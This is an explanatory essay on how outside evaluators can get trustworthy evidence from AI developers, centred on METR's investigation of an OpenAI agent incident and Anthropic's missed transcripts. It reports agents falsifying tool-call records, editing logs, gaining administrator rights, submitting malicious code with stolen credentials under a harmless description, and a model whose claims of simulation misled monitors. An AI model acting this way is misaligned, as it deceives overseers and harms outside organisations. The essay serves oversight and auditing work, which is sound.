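During the second visit, the investigators measured the gap by picking 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of these to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. Six out of fifteen is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 20% to 64%, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about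 the attack. It traced 25% of them and, allowing for missed matches, estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back to study a larger set.

The larger set changed the findings. METR learned only during the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. According to The Indian Express, Cotra told the New York Times that the team discovered the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on its last day in the building. If OpenAI had not offered a third visit, the published report would have lacked both findings, although it would have warned readers that it covered a minority of the activity.

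### Transcripts that agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain false records of tool calls, the entries that show what command an agent ran and what came back. Nobody had edited the transcripts afterwards. The logging software had received false data and recorded it.

All the cases METR found were small and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed a certain word appears to have printed a different one. The agents were testing whether the method worked and apparently had not yet used it to hide anything important.

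The true number is probably higher than 96. The investigators found these cases with an AI classifier, which missed others, including falsification by the agent that had started the message board. They could not rule out a forgery good enough to leave no trace, but they argued that the gap between crude tests and a perfect forgery is so large that they would have expected to see attempts in between. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents would have improved gradually and that the investigators' tools would have caught the intermediate attempts.

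Some agents also edited or deleted log files they could reach from inside their test environments. This did not affect the investigation, because a separate mechanism had recorded the transcripts OpenAI handed over.

Other gaps were accidental. Test environments sometimes crashed and reset, which wiped the agent's recent history from its transcript. By one of METR's estimates, resets removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. A reader would see the agent continue from an earlier point and might not realise anything was missing.

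### Checking the records against each other

With the larger set of transcripts, the investigators had an AI agent try to trace another 100 random messages to their authors. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For six more it found the responsible agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or had lost a passage in a reset. It found no author for the last one. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The first claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share as low as about 95%.

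This check could also miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because OpenAI selected transcripts that mentioned the board and the investigators compared them with messages from that same board. The investigators knew that agents had also shared files through outside services and through Hugging Face itself. Their scans suggested that these routes carried a small minority of the communication, but the scans mainly covered transcripts of agents that had used the board.

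The investigators needed a different way to check the order of events, because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for instance after checking the computer's date, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and predicted each from the surrounding ones. Across about 139,000 predictions the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off.

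That test favors the estimates, because it mostly covers stretches in which agents saw the time often. So the investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions they had picked. The estimates were accurate to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten that fell between such moments. Twenty actions are too few to confirm every time in 1,300 transcripts, and OpenAI supplied the reference times, but the comparison makes a large general error unlikely.

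The investigators also looked for deletions from the message board. Agents sometimes tried to delete or change messages, but no attempt in the transcripts succeeded. Large files provided some additional evidence, because agents had split them into parts and often stated the total number. The investigators found that the stated total matched the number of parts on the board in the vast majority of cases.

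These checks could not cover the last few days before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that ran it, so they could probably have changed or deleted messages. The investigators had no transcripts from that period. METR considers it unlikely that agents materially altered the board but does not rule it out.

### What the investigators had to accept

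OpenAI assured the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators noticed nothing that suggested otherwise, but they had no originals to check against. OpenAI's staff also ran the search that produced the 1,196 transcripts. Tracing the board's messages to the agents that wrote them was a partial check on that search, because if a large group of agents had been left out, many messages would have had no identifiable author. OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board, however, and the check would not have worked if someone had removed the same agents from both. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

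The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the work to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model also used by about 5% of the agents in the incident. These assistants produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

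The assistants also tended to accept the rogue agents' account of themselves. Wijk called the assistants "very credulous", according to The Indian Express. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The assistant that summarised this episode did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second assistant to review the summary, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

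METR noticed no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied about the evidence, but was not confident that it would have detected one. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the assistants this time, but thinks this will probably change in future investigations. The investigators say they could not have done the work without AI in the time they had, which is plainly true, but OpenAI had set that time limit. Repeating part of the analysis with an unrelated model would have shown how much the findings depended on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own machines.

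### Whether the access set a good precedent

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. Shlegeris thinks the agents' massive compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure matters more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. Redwood itself took part in the investigation through Greenblatt, its chief scientist. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, rejects trade secrets as an excuse for limited access, because outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

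OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers, supported publication and would use what it learned to better support future investigations. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months, though in less depth. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way, let them question its researchers, and shared more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. It also raised their rate limits on its models, which let them analyse that much material. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced its judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

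Most encouragingly, when evidence suggested that its first selection was inadequate, OpenAI repeated METR's test on a larger sample, confirmed the problem and supplied most of the missing transcripts. Other developers could do the same. But Shlegeris is right about the scope. Even nearly complete records for one week can leave the public knowing little about the weeks before and after it, and OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the week.

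### Anthropic's missed transcripts

Records can also be missed when a developer is trying to find them all. In July, Anthropic found three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but its search for those runs had missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

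Anthropic discovered the missing set in August while compiling transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 runs was therefore an accurate count of what it had searched, but it left out runs that Anthropic needed to search. An auditor who rechecked a sample of those 141,006 runs would not have found the fourth incident either.

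Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small test. A search that caught only 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like. In a harder test, an outsider would hide a few dozen realistic, invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

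AI reviewers can be misled by the reasoning in a transcript. When Anthropic tested some new monitors on the known incidents, the monitors missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that it was doing no real harm. Anthropic's staff had made a related mistake in July, when they concluded from the models' reasoning that the models believed their targets were simulated. Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. A transcript can reproduce a model's reasoning word for word even when that reasoning misrepresents why the model acted.

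METR is to investigate all four incidents under broader terms than it had at OpenAI. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information.

### The erased search results in the New York Times lawsuit

A developer can also lose work that outsiders do on its systems. In the New York Times copyright lawsuit, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could search its training data for the plaintiffs' articles. The lawyers told the court in a November 2024 letter that they had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, and that on 14 November OpenAI's engineers had erased all the programs and search results stored on one of the machines.

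OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure and file names. The lawyers said that without these, the recovered files couldn't be used to show where OpenAI had used the copied articles in building its models, and that they had to redo a week's work. They also said they had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested. It said the drive was meant only for temporary storage and that there was no reason to think any files had been lost.

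Both sides could be right about the files. Someone could have hashed every file before the accident and confirmed afterwards that the contents had not changed, even though the information linking the files to the training data was gone. An evaluator should therefore preserve and hash file names, folder structure and dates along with the contents.

METR's investigators faced a milder version of the same problem, because their working material stayed at OpenAI when they left. OpenAI sent them their partly written draft and some supporting material the morning after the first visit. But the published report mentions examples they had not collected before leaving and a few early searches they could no longer recall. An outsider who works on a developer's machines should agree with the developer in advance on how to take out a copy of its notes, code and results each day, even if the developer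 must first check the copy for secrets.

### Tests for missing and false records

Sequence numbers are the easiest safeguard to add. The software that launches test runs can number each run as it starts, before anyone knows how the run will end. If July's runs are numbered 40,001 to 48,210, there were 8,210 of them, and an evaluator who receives 8,190 transcripts can ask about the other 20. The developer should send the latest number to someone outside the company every day, along with the day's hash, so that it cannot renumber the runs later. Numbering each action within a run would also help reveal passages lost in a reset.

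A run that someone starts outside the usual software gets no number. An evaluator can look for such runs by comparing the numbered ones with records of the company's computing time. This comparison would be too rough to reveal one short run but might reveal a large undisclosed project.

Random samples show whether a large share of the records is missing. If a share *f* is missing, a sample of *n* items has a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of exposing at least one gap. With 70% missing, as in OpenAI's first selection, three random messages about the attack would give a 97% chance, but with 1% missing, the same chance takes about 350 messages. Sampling is a poor way to find a single hidden incident, because a sample of 350 has only a 3.5% chance of including a particular record out of 10,000.

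The evaluator has to choose the sample itself, from a list the developer has not trimmed, and only after the developer has handed over the records. It should also request records by a simple rule, such as "every ExploitGym run from these seven days that mentions this address." This is easier to check than a selection based on signs of an intrusion, because the evaluator can see exactly what the rule would leave out.

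For a single hidden incident, a second record held by someone else is more useful. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and METR's transcripts also show the agents losing access then. OpenAI could not have changed Hugging Face's records to fit its own. The Next Web describes another case where a wiki's edit history showed agents sharing ways around restrictions and creating backup pages when moderators removed their content. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. Neither fact proves whose agents they were, but the wiki's records revealed activity that OpenAI's monitoring had not.

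Outside records exist only for events that affect outsiders. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the incidents, argues that the public knows about OpenAI's severe internal failures only because the agents also hacked Hugging Face. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, no other company would have had logs to compare.

For events inside the company, the agent must not be able to interfere with the recording software. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat their tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The agents' attempts to edit local log files did not alter OpenAI's separate transcripts, but those transcripts still contained false tool calls because the agents could interfere with what the logging software received.

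A developer can guard against this with a second recorder on a different machine, which observes network connections and other effects directly rather than through the agent's tools. If the transcript shows a harmless command and the second recorder shows a connection to an outside server, an investigator knows that one of the records is wrong. The second recorder should accept no commands from the test environment and should have its own passwords and administrators, since the agents at OpenAI eventually gained administrator rights over a system they shared. This protects the record only from the agent, because the developer still controls both machines.

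## Evidence and communication outside the developer's control

A second recorder can expose an agent that falsifies its own transcript, but a developer that owns both machines can change both records. To guard against this, an evaluator needs an independent channel, meaning a route for evidence or communication that the developer cannot read, alter or close on its own. A copy of the logs on another organisation's server can provide one, as can a private conversation with an employee.

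### Four tests for a channel

An evaluator can test any channel by asking whether the developer can read or alter what passes through it, close it, or punish people for using it. The last question matters because an employee with a private phone that the company can't access may still keep quiet for fear of losing their job.

The questions are about what the developer could do, whatever its intentions. The channel fails the first test if the company's administrators can open an evaluator's messages, even if the company has never opened them.

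| Channel | Can the developer read it? | Alter it? | Close it? | Punish its use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company laptops and chat | Yes, through its administrators | Yes, including by deletion | Yes, by disabling an account | Yes |
| Server run by the evaluator | Only what also passes through the developer's systems | No | It can cut off new evidence, but cannot erase what has arrived | It can refuse to work with the evaluator again |
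| Neutral log custodian | It knows the records, but need not learn which ones the evaluator opens | Not after delivery | It can stop deliveries, but the gap will show | Yes, if it pays the custodian |
| Direct line to staff | Not on private devices | No | It can forbid contact | Yes, by dismissal or a lawsuit |

Company laptops and chat systems fail all four tests, but they give access to the most evidence because they connect to the company's internal databases. An evaluator can reasonably read evidence there but should record its suspicions elsewhere. If it mentions on company chat that the June logs look incomplete, the people who keep those logs may find out before the evaluator has asked for them.

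An evaluator's own server does much better but leaves one gap. Evaluators now use AI to read large amounts of evidence, and the AI often belongs to the company they are evaluating. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied free tokens for METR's assessment of Anthropic, and that METR used them mostly for data analysis. Prompts to a developer's model go to the developer's servers, where they could reveal which explanations the evaluator is considering. There is no evidence that Anthropic looked at METR's prompts. An evaluator can close this gap by getting zero data retention for its analysis as well as its tests, or by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

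A log custodian is an organisation that stores copies of the developer's records. The developer's software encrypts each record and sends it to the custodian as soon as the event happens. The custodian refuses to delete anything before an agreed date, and gives evaluators the records they have a right to see. It can also replace a transcript that has disappeared, whereas a witness, which holds only the roots of a log, can only help prove that the transcript is missing.

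The developer could still switch off the feed to the custodian. The custodian should therefore expect a message every few minutes, even an empty one, and tell the evaluator if one doesn't arrive. It also shouldn't tell the developer which files the evaluator has opened, since this would reveal what the evaluator is investigating.

Employees can explain things that no log contains, such as why a team left a run out of a report. But they are weak on the fourth test, because the company pays them and can dismiss them.

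The evaluator's ability to communicate with the public also needs testing. An evaluator who works in the developer's office can go outside and phone a colleague, so the developer can't physically contain everything the evaluator learns. How much the evaluator may publish depends on the contract.

### METR's publication terms

METR worked under several different sets of terms in 2026, and three of its publications show how much those terms can vary.

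| Publication | Main non-public evidence | Companies' power over the text | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and information from four companies | No approval of the public report, but each company could redact its own information or leave silently | All four stayed, and METR removed some supporting details |
| October review of Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic's internal version of that report | Veto over publication, and a right to redact anything | No redactions |
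| November assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Right to redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The Frontier Risk Report gave companies the least control over the final text. Each company approved the use of its own non-public information, and METR then wrote the public report without needing anyone's permission. A week before publication, it sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. But METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some details that supported its main claims were left out without any note to readers.

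The October review had much stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check, though it made small changes to wording and method after the company's feedback.

An unused veto can still affect what an evaluator writes, because the evaluator knows about it from the start. Nothing indicates that this happened here, but readers have only METR's account to rely on. The review also gave Anthropic little reason to intervene. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from a report that Anthropic wrote.

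In November, Anthropic removed far more from a text that drew on much deeper access. The number of redactions is therefore weak evidence of an evaluator's independence unless readers also know what the evaluator saw, because an evaluator who saw nothing confidential has nothing to redact.

### Eleven weeks of access to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October.

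Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and efficiency, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and figures on how much code its teams were writing. Two Anthropic researchers met frequently with METR's staff and spent much of their time collecting and analysing data for them. According to METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the interviews covered a wide range of topics but excluded particularly sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

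METR also relied on Anthropic for the test results. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. It could question how Anthropic had calculated a score but could not rerun the test.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next year, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. An evaluator that received only the first batch of information might have published a different conclusion.

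Access to private documents also let METR check Anthropic's public wording. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, and described that estimate as more likely too high than too low and a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

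The public statement was true but left out how close the estimate was to the line, which matters because Anthropic uses such estimates to judge whether it has reached the thresholds in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement, which is good evidence that it did not use its redaction rights to hide every unwelcome finding.

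### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether any depended significantly on redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

The evidence left in the public version supports a wide range of conclusions. The central measure, a composite of benchmark scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's firmer judgement that the pace had roughly doubled also drew on evidence that readers can't see.

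thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes the case stronger. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A second evaluator might have interpreted it differently. By METR's own account, readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

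*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would have revealed commercial secrets and might have helped other developers go faster, which would have increased the risks METR was worried about.

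The risk of helping competitors is a good argument against publishing evidence, but a weaker one against showing it to anyone else. Liam Byrne, chair of a UK House of Commons committee, pressed this point in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He noted that Anthropic had declined to share the full report because public disclosure could help competitors, but said this was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

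Parliamentary committees can leak, and their members may lack the expertise to judge the evidence. A government AI institute might be a better second reader. In either case, the developer and the evaluator should arrange this before the work begins, when neither knows what the evaluator will find. The contract could require the evaluator to send the unredacted report to a named public body on the day the public version appears. The developer could then keep secrets from its competitors but could not later prevent the public body from checking the evaluator's reasoning.

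Someone also has to judge whether each redaction is justified. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it did not assess whether the company was right to leave out non-public evidence. A second reader with the full text could make that judgment and tell the public if a redaction protected the company's reputation instead of a secret.

### Evaluators with company laptops

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, which McCandlish described as separate from the work behind the November assessment. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

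Anthropic said it could not veto this team's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It could require narrowly defined redactions, and METR could publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. These publication terms are better than those METR had in the October review, but nobody outside the two organisations settles disputes over what counts as "narrow".

The company hardware, by contrast, gives the developer more control. Whoever administers a laptop can usually see what is on it and lock its user out. If the METR team kept its notes and drafts only on those machines, Anthropic could read them before METR had reached its conclusions. An evaluator can read evidence on the company's laptop and write its analysis on its own computer, if the contract allows it to take notes out. Otherwise, it can at least send a hash of its notes to its own office each evening,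 so that it can later prove if someone has changed them.

Most evaluators will have less access than METR, which is at the highest of three levels Anthropic is developing. At the lowest level, an evaluator conducts a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, started at this level. At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.

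These terms came out of a negotiation. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October, METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. METR's reputation lets it bargain for such terms, but a smaller evaluator may have to accept what it is offered.

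### Staff who fear dismissal

METR's proposal for private interviews can work only if employees feel safe speaking. A developer could dismiss a researcher for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and the researcher might say the real reason was talking to an evaluator.

Outsiders couldn't tell from these statements who was right, because they wouldn't know what information the researcher had shared or with what permission. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, but it could also use a rule about secrets as a pretext for dismissing people who tell an evaluator something embarrassing. The public announcement might look the same in both cases.

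The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Employees who aren't sure what they may disclose will tend to say much less than they're allowed to. Suppose 20 people know about a serious problem, and each has an independent 10% chance of telling an evaluator. The chance that at least one of them speaks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 1%, the chance that anyone speaks falls to about 18%. These figures are invented, and colleagues who hear the same rumours don't act independently, but a modest increase in each person's caution can make it much less likely that anyone speaks.

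Staff take much less risk in talking to an evaluator when the developer has approved the contact. According to METR's *Updates*, METR published the results of one such exercise on 22 October. Over three weeks, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found several new weaknesses. But official cooperation like this doesn't show whether employees would feel free to talk to an evaluator unofficially.

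Before an evaluation starts, the developer could give its staff a written list of the topics they may discuss with the evaluator and the systems they may use. Employees could ask a lawyer who works for neither the developer nor the evaluator about anything the list does not cover. The developer could also agree to tell the evaluator if it disciplines anyone who took part in the evaluation, and to let an outside arbitrator examine the case. The developer could then defend its reasons without publishing the details, and the employee could contest them.

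Private interviews can still expose a source. If an evaluator asks to see only the engineer who knows about a missing log, the company can easily guess who supplied the information. An evaluator can hide its source by interviewing everyone on a team for the same length of time and asking the same questions. Legal protection for whistleblowers often covers reports to regulators but may not cover a conversation with a nonprofit.

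### How auditors confirm a bank balance

Financial auditors have long dealt with companies that might tamper with evidence before the auditor sees it. Suppose a company says it has $100 million in a bank. The auditor asks the bank to confirm the balance, because someone at the company could have forged a bank statement.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies, governs this process through a standard called AS 2310. The auditor has to choose which items to confirm, send the requests directly to the bank and receive the replies directly from it. If the company handled the letters, it could change the address, intercept the reply or write one itself.

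The German payments company Wirecard shows what can happen when auditors don't get evidence directly from an independent source. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in the Philippines, probably did not exist. The two banks named in its documents said Wirecard was not their customer and the documents were false. The Financial Times reported that month that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had failed for more than three years to ask a bank in Singapore directly about accounts where Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly managed the money.

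The trustee's apparent confirmation of the balances made the evidence look independent, but the auditor had not checked with the organisation that would have known whether the money was there. Although AS 2310 did not apply to Wirecard, the international auditing standards of the time already required auditors to keep control of their confirmation requests, and this sound rule did not prevent the failure.

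An AI evaluator could use the same method for facts that other organisations can confirm. Developers often rent computers from cloud companies, which know how much computing time they sold and when. An evaluator that suspects a hidden training run could write to the cloud company for its figures and compare them with the developer's. It could also ask a company that builds tests for the developer whether any incidents occurred during those tests. For example, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests built by the same partner.

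The developer would have to authorise the other company to answer, as a bank's customer does, and could refuse. But a refusal would be informative, and the contract could require the evaluator to report it.

AS 2310 also covers services that pass electronic requests and replies between auditors and banks. If the audited company can override the service's controls, for example because of a financial relationship, the auditor is not allowed to use that service. This rule would be hard to meet in AI, because some of the largest cloud companies have invested billions of dollars in the developers that rent their computers. A cloud company with such an investment may still answer honestly, but it has more to lose from a bad result than a bank has when a customer's balance is small.

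### Records that brokers cannot rewrite

US securities law offers a precedent for preserving records. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) specifies which records brokers must keep and for how long. They must keep business messages, for instance, for at least three years. Brokers that store records electronically must use either storage that nobody can rewrite or erase during the required period, or a system with an audit trail that can reconstruct the original after any change or deletion.

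The broker usually keeps the records itself, but the rule gives regulators another way to get them. For many years, a broker that stored its records electronically had to name an outside party that could retrieve them and had promised the SEC in writing to do so if the broker did not. Since 2023, a broker has been able to name one of its own senior executives instead. This option is cheaper and exposes the records to fewer people, but it fails the fourth test because the broker can dismiss the executive.

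An AI developer could keep its logs on its own systems, in storage that blocks deletion, and give an outside organisation a working login. This would protect against the developer refusing to hand over records, but less well against it tampering with its own storage. Sending hashes of each day's logs to an evaluator would partly protect against such tampering.

The rule has been hard to enforce where people can avoid the official systems, because even a log that nobody can rewrite omits conversations held elsewhere. In September 2022, the SEC announced that 16 Wall Street firms would pay more than $1.1 billion in penalties because their employees had discussed business in private messages that the firms did not preserve.

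A rule that employees must keep all business messages on company systems makes the record more complete, but it also stops them from talking to an evaluator where the company can't read the conversation. An AI developer that adopts such a rule should exempt conversations with evaluators, who can keep their own record of what employees tell them.

### Who keeps the logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with logs mainly in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the system.

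Public authorities can obtain the logs through a reasoned request, which makes the Act stronger than a voluntary promise. But the companies keep the logs, and none of these articles requires a copy with an outside custodian, storage that nobody can rewrite, or hashes that would expose an edit. A company that altered a log before handing it over would be breaking the law, but the authority might have no way to notice.

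These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new start dates of December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The log rules also apply to a developer of general-purpose models only if it supplies a high-risk system, so they don't cover the records of a typical safety evaluation.

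### The price of outside custody

Every copy of a record kept outside the developer is another copy that someone can steal. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents, the theft of an API key and an accidentally exposed route to internal data, which show that even a careful evaluator can have security gaps. A custodian that held the logs of several developers would be an even more attractive target.

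Splitting the encryption key among several custodians reduces this risk. Adi Shamir described how to do it in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Suppose the key is the number 42. The developer's software picks a random number, say 10, and draws the line *y* = 42 + 10*x*. It gives three custodians the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 52, 62 and 72. Any two custodians can work out the line and read off the key at *x* = 0. One custodian alone learns nothing, because a line through its single point could start anywhere. (Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock.)

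If each of the three custodians has an independent 5% chance of leaking its share (an illustrative figure), the chance that at least two leak is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The same calculation applies to losing the key by accident, since any two shares can restore it. The developer's software should generate a new key every day so that a leaked key exposes only one day's records.

Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents in 2026. If they averaged one megabyte each, which is only a guess, they would take up about 481 terabytes and cost roughly $10,000 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Removing customers' personal data, checking who may see what, and answering evaluators' requests would take far more money and time than storage. A developer could reduce this work by sending the custodian full copies of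 evaluation runs and incident files, and only hashes of everything else.

An evaluator that insists on independence may also get less access. A company may show visitors more on its own machines, where it can see what they open, than it would send to an outside server. When Anthropic gave METR its deepest access, it also supplied the hardware. An evaluator that refused to work on company equipment might keep more independent notes but see much less evidence. For most evaluations, it makes sense to read material on the company's machines but insist on keeping the evaluator's notes and drafts, the hashes of what it saw, and its conversations with staff outside the company's control.

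Financial ties to the developer can compromise an outside party even if it passes every technical test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic is paying for its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

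Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture is large enough to afford losing Anthropic's fees, but a small custodian whose only customers are two or three AI developers is not.

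METR avoids most financial dependence on the companies it evaluates. It takes no payment from them and is funded by donations, which it does not accept from employees of frontier AI companies. But the companies give it free tokens, and if they stopped, METR would have to buy tokens or do less. Donations also depend on donors' continued interest, so they are an unreliable way to fund a custodian that has to keep records for years.

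A custodian could instead be paid from a common fund to which every developer contributes a fixed share. The fund's managers, not the developers, would choose the custodian and set its fee. Each contract should run for longer than the records have to be kept, and the developers should pay in advance, so that none of them can punish the custodian for handing over an embarrassing file.

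## Who writes the incident report

A custodian can keep a developer's logs safe, but nobody will ask for a particular file unless they suspect that something went wrong. Outsiders often learn of a failure from an incident report, an account that the developer sends to a regulator, a victim or the public. An incident report involves five decisions, and current rules leave most of them to the developer.

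| Decision | Who makes it | What limits the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the event | The developer, unless an outsider sees the effects first | Very little, since deadlines usually start only when the developer knows |
| Classifying it | The developer | An authority can disagree, if it hears about the event some other way |
| Choosing what to include | The developer | A short list of required facts, and penalties for false statements |
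| Choosing when to send it | The law for reportable events, otherwise the developer | Deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days |
| Choosing who sees it | The law names an authority; the developer usually decides whether to tell the public | Other laws, such as privacy rules, sometimes require notice to the people affected |

Noticing and classifying events matter most, because if the developer misses an event or decides it doesn't count as an incident, there will be no report to check.

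### Present reporting laws

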